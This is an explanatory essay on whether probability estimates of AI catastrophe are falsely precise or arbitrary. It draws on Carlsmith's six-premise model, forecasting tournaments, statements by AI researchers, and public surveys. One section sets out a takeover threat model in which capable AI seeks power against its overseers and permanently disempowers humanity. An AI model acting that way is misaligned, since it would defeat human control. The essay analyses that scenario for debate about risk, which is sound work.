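# Are numerical estimates of AI catastrophe falsely precise, and are their authors selected for concern?

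## What are people doing when they put a number on AI doom?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. AI researchers have shared such estimates for years, and the published values range from a fraction of 1% to almost 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no percentage but thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

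These people don't all mean the same thing by doom. Some mean the death of every human. Others also count the collapse of civilization, or a future in which people survive but no longer control their own society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported Amodei's 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which doesn't specify an outcome. Some estimates cover the next ten years, others run to 2070 or 2100, and some have no deadline. Two people with the same views about AI could therefore report different numbers.

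Some people who give numbers doubt that the numbers mean much. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN, as Axios reported, that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Subjective and conditional probability

Estimates of AI doom are subjective probabilities, which philosophers also call credences. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or from 0% to 100%) that represents how strongly a person believes a claim, whether or not they have data on how often similar events happen. An insurer that has covered a million drivers can base its estimates on how many had accidents, but nobody has a record of civilizations that built advanced AI.

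Suppose a host wonders whether her friend Anna will come to dinner on Friday. Anna has just started a new job and may have to work late. The host has no past Fridays to count, but she knows a little about the job, and she thinks it 60% likely that Anna will get away in time. Even then Anna may be too tired to come, so the host puts the chance that she comes, if she gets away, at 50%. This 50% is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. In symbols it is P(comes | free), where the bar means "given". To get the chance that both things happen, the host multiplies:

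P(free and comes) = P(free) × P(comes | free) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

So the host should think it 30% likely that Anna turns up. The 50% is the chance that Anna comes if she is free, so if the host mistakenly used the overall figure of 30% for the second step, she would count the new job twice and get 18%. The host could also overlook another way for Anna to come. If Anna might call in sick and come to dinner anyway, 30% is too low, because it covers only the evenings when work lets her go.

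The host also has to buy food, and whatever she buys commits her to some view about Anna, even if she never puts a number on it. People who defend numerical estimates of AI risk often reason the same way about AI policy.

### Guesses, models and panels

Most figures reported in newspapers are overall guesses. One person weighs everything they know and names a number, and nobody else can see the steps in between.

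A doom model is an explicit calculation. Its author writes the argument for catastrophe as a series of premises or scenarios, gives each a probability, and combines the probabilities by a stated rule. When the premises form a chain, as in the dinner example, each premise's probability assumes that the earlier steps hold, and is called its premise value. The inputs are still subjective, but other people can check the model's structure and substitute their own values.

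The remaining method is to ask a panel. Researchers put the same question to many people and usually report the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. The median reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it doesn't reflect a single line of reasoning, since one panelist may have built a careful model while another typed in whatever felt right.

### Carlsmith's six premises

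The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a much-discussed doom model in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI system whose goals are slightly wrong might try to gain and keep power over people. Such a system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which Carlsmith notes is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread.

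He divided the argument into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each value in the table is conditional on the premises above it, and the last column gives the running product.

| Premise, in plain words | Premise value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for them. | 65% | 65% |
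| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage). | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
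| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the "~5%" in the report's abstract. These values also imply that Carlsmith thought it 13.5% likely that AI systems would seek power on a trillion-dollar scale by 2070, and that he expected humanity to stop this before it was completely disempowered in more than half of those cases. The third and fifth premises lower the estimate most, since each cuts the running product by 60%. A reader who finds 5% far too low or far too high can check whether they disagree with those two values.

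Carlsmith's 5% covers only futures in which all six of his premises hold, so it is not quite his p(doom). He writes that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including other ways it might cause an existential catastrophe. The 5% doesn't include a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, for instance. It isn't an estimate of extinction either, because permanent loss of control would satisfy the sixth premise even if nobody died.

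In May 2022, a little over a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith added a note to the abstract saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The estimate is the product of six probabilities, one for each premise, but the note doesn't give their new values. Raising the third and fifth from 40% to 60% each, and leaving the others the same, would more than double the total, to 11.6%. The large increase may therefore come from two fairly modest changes of mind, but readers can't tell from the total which premises he revised.

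Carlsmith gives numbers even though he accepts that thinking about what will happen decades from now is "famously hard". He thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", and he points out that anyone who tries to influence the future is already making bets about it, with or without a forecast. He chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. He writes that he mainly hoped to set out the argument in a way that helps people debate it, and that he did not want to push a specific number.

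He asked readers to treat the figures as tentative. He called the 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and warned that the probabilities are subjective, the claims are imprecisely defined, and the argument has many steps. The table shows the imprecision in the claims. Premise 4 has a rough threshold in dollars, but premise 3 depends on the phrase "much harder", which two readers who both answer 40% may interpret differently.

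### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known panel estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together experts in fields such as AI, biological risk and nuclear weapons with superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants forecast the long-run risks along with dozens of nearer events, and the organizers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Participants also argued with one another in writing, but few changed their minds. The median forecast for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the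 median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The two groups' estimates for AI therefore differed by about a factor of eight, after months in which each group could read the other's reasons. In percentage points, they disagreed more about AI than about any of the other risks.

### The statements of September 2026

Until recently, few people followed these exercises. That changed on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios.

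Press accounts have muddled what Coxon and his former colleagues said. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted their posts directly. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Unlike Coxon, Hubinger had not resigned, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* identified him as a current employee. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, but he gave no figure either.

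The Irish Times later combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, crediting a "whistleblower" at Anthropic with a forecast of more than 10% by 2030. (Coxon also rejects the word "whistleblower" because he says he gave away no company secrets, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.) The error makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% over the first four. Hubinger probably wouldn't spread the risk evenly. The International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported a follow-up in which he called the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems improve themselves.

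Hubinger's figure is an overall guess, and his follow-up shows how much such a guess can leave out. It combines at least two estimates, the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Someone who puts these at 50% and 20% arrives at 10%, and someone who puts them at 12% and 85% arrives at almost the same figure. The first person thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to arrive in that time but that humanity would probably survive it, while the second doubts it will arrive that soon but thinks it would very likely kill everyone. They would want quite different policies, even though they would post the same number on X.

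Hubinger's 10% is about 26 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, for a period roughly an eighth as long. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the superforecasters answered in 2022 and AI has advanced enormously since then. But some newer forecasts are also low. Two weeks after the posts, Tim Harford cited the Automatic AI Risks Outlook in the Financial Times, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, even though a billion deaths would fall far short of extinction.

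Harford asked what a sensible estimate would even look like, and suspected that trading p(doom) figures might be a way to avoid serious conversations about AI. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by The Irish Times, goes further and concludes from the spread of the estimates that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so we learn little about the world from them. Her inference is a bit hasty, because a wide spread shows that most of the forecasters must be badly off, but some could still have good reasons, and we have to examine those reasons to find out. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, which is hard to reconcile with complete cluelessness.

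These estimates can also be misunderstood outside AI companies. Inside one, as Axios observed, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Although both figures would be written as "10%", an aircraft maker would base its figure on test flights and failure rates, while Hubinger's post relied on his own judgment, which may be very well informed.

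Other critics focused on the people involved. The Hindustan Times reported that nonprofit researchers who had long warned of catastrophe quickly amplified Coxon's post, and that some of their groups' funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Some promoters of AI saw a coordinated campaign for regulation. Even if there was no such campaign, a community that formed around a worry may not be well placed to judge how likely it is to come true.

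Critics make three charges against numerical estimates of AI catastrophe. The charge of false precision is that a percentage, and even more so a product of six percentages, makes a hunch look more exact and authoritative than the evidence can support. The charge of arbitrariness is that only the modeler's judgment determines the premise values, so another reasonable person could choose different ones and get a very different result. The charge of selection is that the people who build, fund and respond to these models mostly already thought the risk was high, which would push the published numbers up. Defenders reply that everyone who takes a position on AI risk relies on assumptions like these, and that writing them down as numbers lets other people find the ones they reject, which prose would hide.

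## What exactly does the charge of false precision say?

People who accuse AI forecasters of false precision can mean at least four things. They may object to the number of digits in an estimate, to the narrowness of its range, to the way a percentage makes it seem as authoritative as estimates from better-tested fields, or to the use of any number at all. Answering one objection may not answer the others.

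### Four complaints

The simplest form of the charge is that estimates have more digits than the evidence supports. The blogger Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that anyone who put the chance of humans landing on Mars before 2050 at 45.11782% would sound mad. Estimates of AI risk are rarely that bad. Carlsmith's six values multiply to 5.1376%, and he reported about 5%. But The Irish Times cites a 2023 estimate in which nine forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. If that figure is an average, one forecaster moving by four and a half points would shift it by half a point, so the last digit means very little. Extra digits can add accuracy, though. Alexander points to studies in which superforecasters' exact figures, such as 23%, came closer to what happened than the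 same figures rounded to 20%.

The complaint about range is that a bare "10%" doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it. She might be very surprised if her estimate moved to 3% or 30% next year, or she might half expect it. Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to carry this information. He would give 50% for heads on a fair coin, and also 50% for a coin that he suspects is biased without knowing which way. He is right about a single toss. But suppose the second coin favors one side 90% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favored one. After one toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the next is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while for the fair coin it is still 50%. Two identical estimates can therefore differ greatly in how much they should change after one observation. Alexander answers that people who want to know how much evidence supports a number can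 ask.

Borrowed authority is a different problem because it depends on the audience. Most percentages people see in daily life, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from tested procedures. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, concedes that listeners assume the same about an AI researcher's 20% estimate. He compares the researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, then later admits that he guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser honestly believed the number.

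Hubinger's post drew this complaint within days. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that his 10% estimate "sounds scientific" and gives authority to a wild claim, though she also gave his deadline as 2030, which is earlier than he had said. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people without technical training take the figure for an expert estimate, even though no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

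The last complaint, which goes furthest, is that nobody should put a number on the risk at all. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) likened the estimates to a late-night dorm room conversation in which people assign probabilities to things without any framework for doing so. Some forecasters partly agree, including Hinton, who gives a figure but calls all such figures guesses.

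A wide range would answer the complaints about digits and narrowness. If Hubinger had written "somewhere between 1% and 50%", nobody could have accused him of hiding his uncertainty. But the range wouldn't have answered the complaint about borrowed authority, and might have made it worse, because it looks like a confidence interval, which statisticians calculate from data. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no number is warranted. The 1% and the 50% are numbers too, and Hubinger would need a reason for not putting the lower end at one in a million. Only a range from 0% to 100% avoids this problem, and it is useless. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers don't have to ask for it as probabilities.

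### The missing reference class

The most detailed case that no number is warranted is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence, because a probability has no authority of its own. They think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic in only three ways: inferring the probability from past cases (induction), deriving it from a theory (deduction), or relying on personal judgment.

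Induction needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. An insurer can use last year's drivers in the same city. A different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20% or so, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Choosing a class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and each class has its own frequency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

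In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander showed how much a base rate can depend on the choice of reference class. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed everybody, which suggests a base rate of 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent species of early human has arisen from another and wiped it out about a dozen times, which suggests 100%. People in his circle call trading such examples "reference class tennis". Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that it can't settle the question, but he concludes that forecasters have to weigh the arguments some other way, while they conclude that there is nothing solid to weigh.

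Molly Hickman, of the forecasting site Metaculus, answered that many of the gravest risks lack a clear reference class and that governments have to think about them anyway. Nuclear weapons, for example, have been used in only one war. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton compared forecasting their use to predicting a modern American election from only the results before 1804. He still thought forecasting worthwhile because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the danger.

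Hickman's best evidence is the invasion of Ukraine. On December 15, 2021, when *Foreign Policy* judged that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by January 28 and to 70% by February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article denying that Russia would invade. Russia invaded on February 24. The forecasters' numbers were more useful than the headlines, even though they had no tidy data set. But they could draw on a long history of invasions, and they knew an army was gathering at the border. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, because they say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree and that AI extinction lacks one to a much greater degree than any war.

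### Asteroids and space shuttles

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk of extinction by asteroid, although no human has seen such an impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can extrapolate to large ones from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear tests, with a few assumptions from physics, help scientists estimate how large an impact must be to fill the sky with enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that size.

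This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. The unknowns about AI concern future technology and how people will govern it. The closest thing to a theory that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need. These rest on the assumption that it would need about as much as a human brain, and on further assumptions about how much a brain uses. Even if the estimates were right, they wouldn't show how likely people are to lose control of such a system.

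A reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it, and then work out what a deflection mission would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human effort, and companies already try to make it controllable so that customers will buy it. A p(doom) of 10% could therefore mean 10% despite everything people will do to prevent disaster, or 10% if they do nothing more than they do now. Policymakers mainly want to know how much a given measure would lower the risk, which they can't work out from the figure alone.

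The philosopher Huw Price doubts that decision-makers can hold out for estimates as good as the asteroid one. In risk management, writes Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and people have to extract them from experts' qualitative judgments. They use them anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Nobody had run large statistical trials. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than the medians of AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT. Someone still had to decide whether to launch, and it would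 have been no help to call both figures unfounded. (The shuttle program eventually lost two of its 135 flights, close to the engineers' estimate.)

Price's Challenger example shows that a contested probability can be good enough to act on, but it applies less well to AI. As he says, the engineers who warned about the shuttle had designed the system they were worried about, so their expertise was unusually clear. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can only extrapolate from weaker systems. Whether a particular p(doom) is good enough to act on depends on the reasons behind it.

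### How much of Alexander's defense the critics accept

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without induction or deduction, forecasters are left with subjective probabilities, which the two call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the spread of forecasts within the XPT. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI might take over critical systems by persuading their operators, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They argue separately that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't justify trusting a forecast of extinction.

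Alexander defends such numbers on two grounds. First, words are too coarse. Suppose a team of experts studies the rockets and concludes that a Mars landing by 2050 is unlikely. A space agency might make one plan if "unlikely" means 5% and quite another if it means 25%, so the team leader may as well give the percentage. Second, some people's estimates are useful guides to decisions. When Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment, a trader who relies on estimates like this will do better over many such questions than one who picks numbers at random. Alexander thinks that a number that behaves like a probability in every practical respect should be called one, even if the event can only happen once.

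Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this. They write that Alexander refutes the view that assigning probabilities to unique events is wrong in principle. They don't object to forecasting extinction from AI as an academic exercise, and they think the forecasts might help companies make private decisions. But they argue that these particular forecasts are too unreliable to justify public policy, though they allow that this could change.

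Alexander also concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but says that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. The argument from Samotsvety's 17% therefore doesn't automatically extend to extinction.

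One part of Alexander's defense doesn't work, his claim that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If this person is asked separately whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will take control but leave people alive, and whether it will do neither, answering 50% each time gives a total of 150%. If the person starts from the list of three outcomes, ignorance seems to mean a third for each. The answer depends on how the possibilities are divided up, so ignorance alone can't supply a number. Alexander makes much the same objection to people who list a hundred possible futures and give extinction 1%. His practical advice still holds, since he also thinks that nobody is this ignorant. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more dangerous than trivial inventions.

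### From fear to number and back

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when an estimate reaches the government, the number adds an appearance of rigor but no information. In their account, an expert turns a vague fear into a percentage, and a policymaker without much practice in thinking about small probabilities turns it back into a vague feeling, such as "alarming" or "probably fine".

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which would put their limit for an optimist at roughly 0.015%.

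Hickman's reply is that words do worse. She cites a study that asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases for likelihood meant to them, and they gave very different percentages for the same phrase. She complains that Narayanan and Kapoor use such a phrase themselves when they call the risk "negligible". (This is a little unfair, since they recommended policies that would help *even if* the risk is negligible.)

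Khan's remark supports both sides. She and the experts drew opposite conclusions from the same 15%, so giving a number doesn't always convey what the speaker means by it. But the experts were bewildered only because she had given a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, they would probably have assumed she agreed with them.

### Two objections that better numbers wouldn't meet

Harford argues that even an accurate forecast may not help the person who uses it. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers, whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. The forecast may have been perfectly right, but the planners never thought seriously about what form the computing would take, and much of it went into laptops and game consoles, which the company didn't make. Similarly,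 someone who knew only that p(doom) was exactly 8% wouldn't know whether to start by guarding biology labs, power grids or the AI companies' own servers. The objection is stronger against Hubinger's single figure than against Carlsmith's model, which at least describes a route to disaster.

Carissa Véliz is more worried about what predictions do to the people who believe them. According to a summary by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she argues in her TED Talk *Beware the Power of Prediction* that predictions are often instruments of power that help bring about the events they describe. She told The Irish Times that panic over forecasts of doom increases risk, because frightened people may freeze or give power to undeserving people who promise safety. She also suspects that some people issue these warnings partly as a marketing strategy.

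Véliz's objection isn't really about precision, since a well-founded 10% would frighten people just as much as an invented one. A warning can also be correct even if the person giving it profits from it, and a prediction can defeat itself by leading people to take precautions. But Véliz has identified a real harm in publishing alarming numbers, and forecasters who defend them as a harmless way to speak clearly tend not to mention it.

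### Reasons that citizens can assess

The political part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to answer than the statistical part. They write in AI as Normal Technology that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anybody an explanation, because people can take the odds or leave them. A government that restricts its citizens because of a probability estimate does owe them an explanation, and it can only get one from the forecaster. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. It would harm the people and companies who benefit from such models, and "experts feel it's about 10%" is a poor reason to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would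 help under a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

They reissued the essay in autumn 2026. By then Coxon had resigned, and Amodei and other AI chief executives had called for a slowdown, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reported. In a new preface for AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024, but that they don't think forecasters intend to mislead anyone and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public for their forecasts about AI. They aren't asking safety advocates to stop using probabilities. They mainly want policymakers to understand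 that these figures, unlike almost all the other forecasts policymakers see, don't come from a validated method.

In their follow-up essay for AI as Normal Technology, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations they received. Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-utility calculations, which multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, for biological risks but reject them for extinction by AI.

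This is consistent with their main argument, because past pandemics provide a reference class. But if the difference between the two risks is a matter of degree, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor leave that decision to policymakers, who should see how a forecaster arrived at a number and judge whether the justification meets a threshold they are comfortable with.

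### Who has to prove what?

In a comment under the original essay in AI as Normal Technology, Aryeh Englander asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. He was happy to look for policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

Alexander calls the cruder version of this mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the argument that the future is completely uncertain and everything will therefore be fine. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future. Alexander answers that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, the lack of a base rate for starships would reassure nobody.

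Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite commit this fallacy, since they never infer from the uncertainty that the risk is low. But when they say that restrictions would probably raise the risk, they compare the chance of extinction with restrictions to the chance without them, and by their own account nobody can estimate either. People can sometimes know that something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A driver can be sure that a seat belt makes her safer and have no idea how likely she is to crash. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a similar argument to show that AI restrictions raise the risk, and their skepticism about forecasts can't provide one.

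Narayanan and Kapoor defend a one-sided standard in a footnote. They accept that forecasters could underestimate or overestimate the risk, and they suspect that overestimates arise partly because worried people are drawn to forecasting. They examine only the reasons for overestimation because people cite high estimates to justify limits on freedom, and they think whoever wants such limits has to justify the estimates.

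Price thinks the burden of proof is instead on those who want to dismiss the risk. They must show that it is extremely small, because wrongly dismissing a risk to eight billion people would do so much harm. He borrows two comparisons from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. Emergency rooms do the reverse, and treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is worse. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who propose restricting AI, as courts put it on prosecutors. Price takes the emergency room's approach to warnings about AI.

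Some invented numbers help to test the two positions. A policy is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of extinction, r is the share of that risk which the policy removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. Suppose a government values eight billion lives at $1 million each, for a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the policy would remove a tenth of the risk at a cost of $500 billion. The policy breaks even when p is about 0.06%. Someone who supports it on these terms has to believe that the risk is higher than that. Someone who says it isn't worth the money has to believe that the risk is lower, or else dispute one of the other inputs. Neither of them can avoid taking a position on p.

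Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this one because the loss is so large that even an unreliable estimate of 1% would justify drastic measures. They have a point. Price admits that people could abuse his principle to forbid almost anything if they took tiny probabilities of enormous disasters seriously, though he replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. But we still have to decide whether to take drastic measures, even if we refuse to calculate.

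The principle about freedom does create an asymmetry. If the state forbids a developer to release a model, the developer can demand reasons, and a stranger's hunch isn't enough. But people whom a company exposes to danger without their consent can also demand a justification, and "nobody can estimate the danger" isn't much of one. Véliz told The Irish Times that those who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and compared the executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis. So both sides bear a burden of proof, and it should grow with what each side is asking for. A government needs much weaker evidence to make companies report accidents than to halt all development.

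People who say no precautions are needed also have a great deal to prove. Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about Khan implies a p(doom) of 0.015% for a techno-optimist, which is 1,500 times that rate. The comparison is rough, because Price's figure is for a single flight and a p(doom) usually covers decades.

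## Are the probabilities fed into the models arbitrary?

Critics say that the probabilities people put into models of AI catastrophe are arbitrary. In one sense they obviously are, since Carlsmith was free to enter 70% instead of 40% for his third premise. The more serious charge is that his beliefs about AI didn't determine the number, so he would have entered a different one on another day or if the question had been worded differently.

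Researchers can check whether the probabilities are arbitrary by rewording a question to see whether the answers stay roughly the same, asking the same person again later, or comparing the answers of people who know the subject well. Few researchers have run such checks on individual premises, so most of the evidence concerns overall forecasts of extinction.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of various disasters. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

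In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same group ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. The respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

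Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate of the total risk fell by a factor of 750,000 when the units changed. An estimate that depends this much on the units is unreliable.

The institute had changed both the answer format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. Ezra Karger, its research director, described a further experiment in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest one left. Karger thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their opinion stayed the same, but they had no particular number in mind.

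The phrase "1 in X" may itself also affect people's estimates. In experiments with 975 adults, *1-in-X bias* found that health risks seem larger when written as, say, 1 in 12 than as an equal ratio such as 3 in 36. *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola* (2025) found the same effect among 1,318 people, for both mild and severe outcomes. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming, people who aren't alarmed will choose a bigger X. But these experiments tested how people read ratios, not how they come up with them, and such a bias is unlikely to explain more than a small part of a 750,000-fold drop.

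The lower answer isn't necessarily better. The examples taught people what small probabilities look like, but they also suggested that the right answer was small. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. That is a reason to distrust the 5% if extinction is a rare event, but whether it is rare is what's in dispute.

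### Other surveys of the public

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found a similar clash among American adults. When it offered them a choice of phrases, 66% called extinction from AI in the next ten years "not at all likely". When it later asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the average was 26%, according to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. The different time periods account for some of the clash, but 46% had chosen "not at all likely" even for the next fifty years. The percentages also varied widely. The most common answer was only about 1% (Rethink Priorities, 2024), so the median wasn't a typical answer.

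The answer options in a survey can also limit how low an estimate can go. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes one survey whose lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who thought extinction practically impossible had to report a 1% risk. Another survey offered eighteen options, six of them below 1%.

The same post also reports a rewording that made no significant difference. In a survey of 395 people who typed in their own percentages, some were asked how likely humans were to "go extinct" and others how likely humans were to "be wiped out". The medians for the two groups combined were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years.

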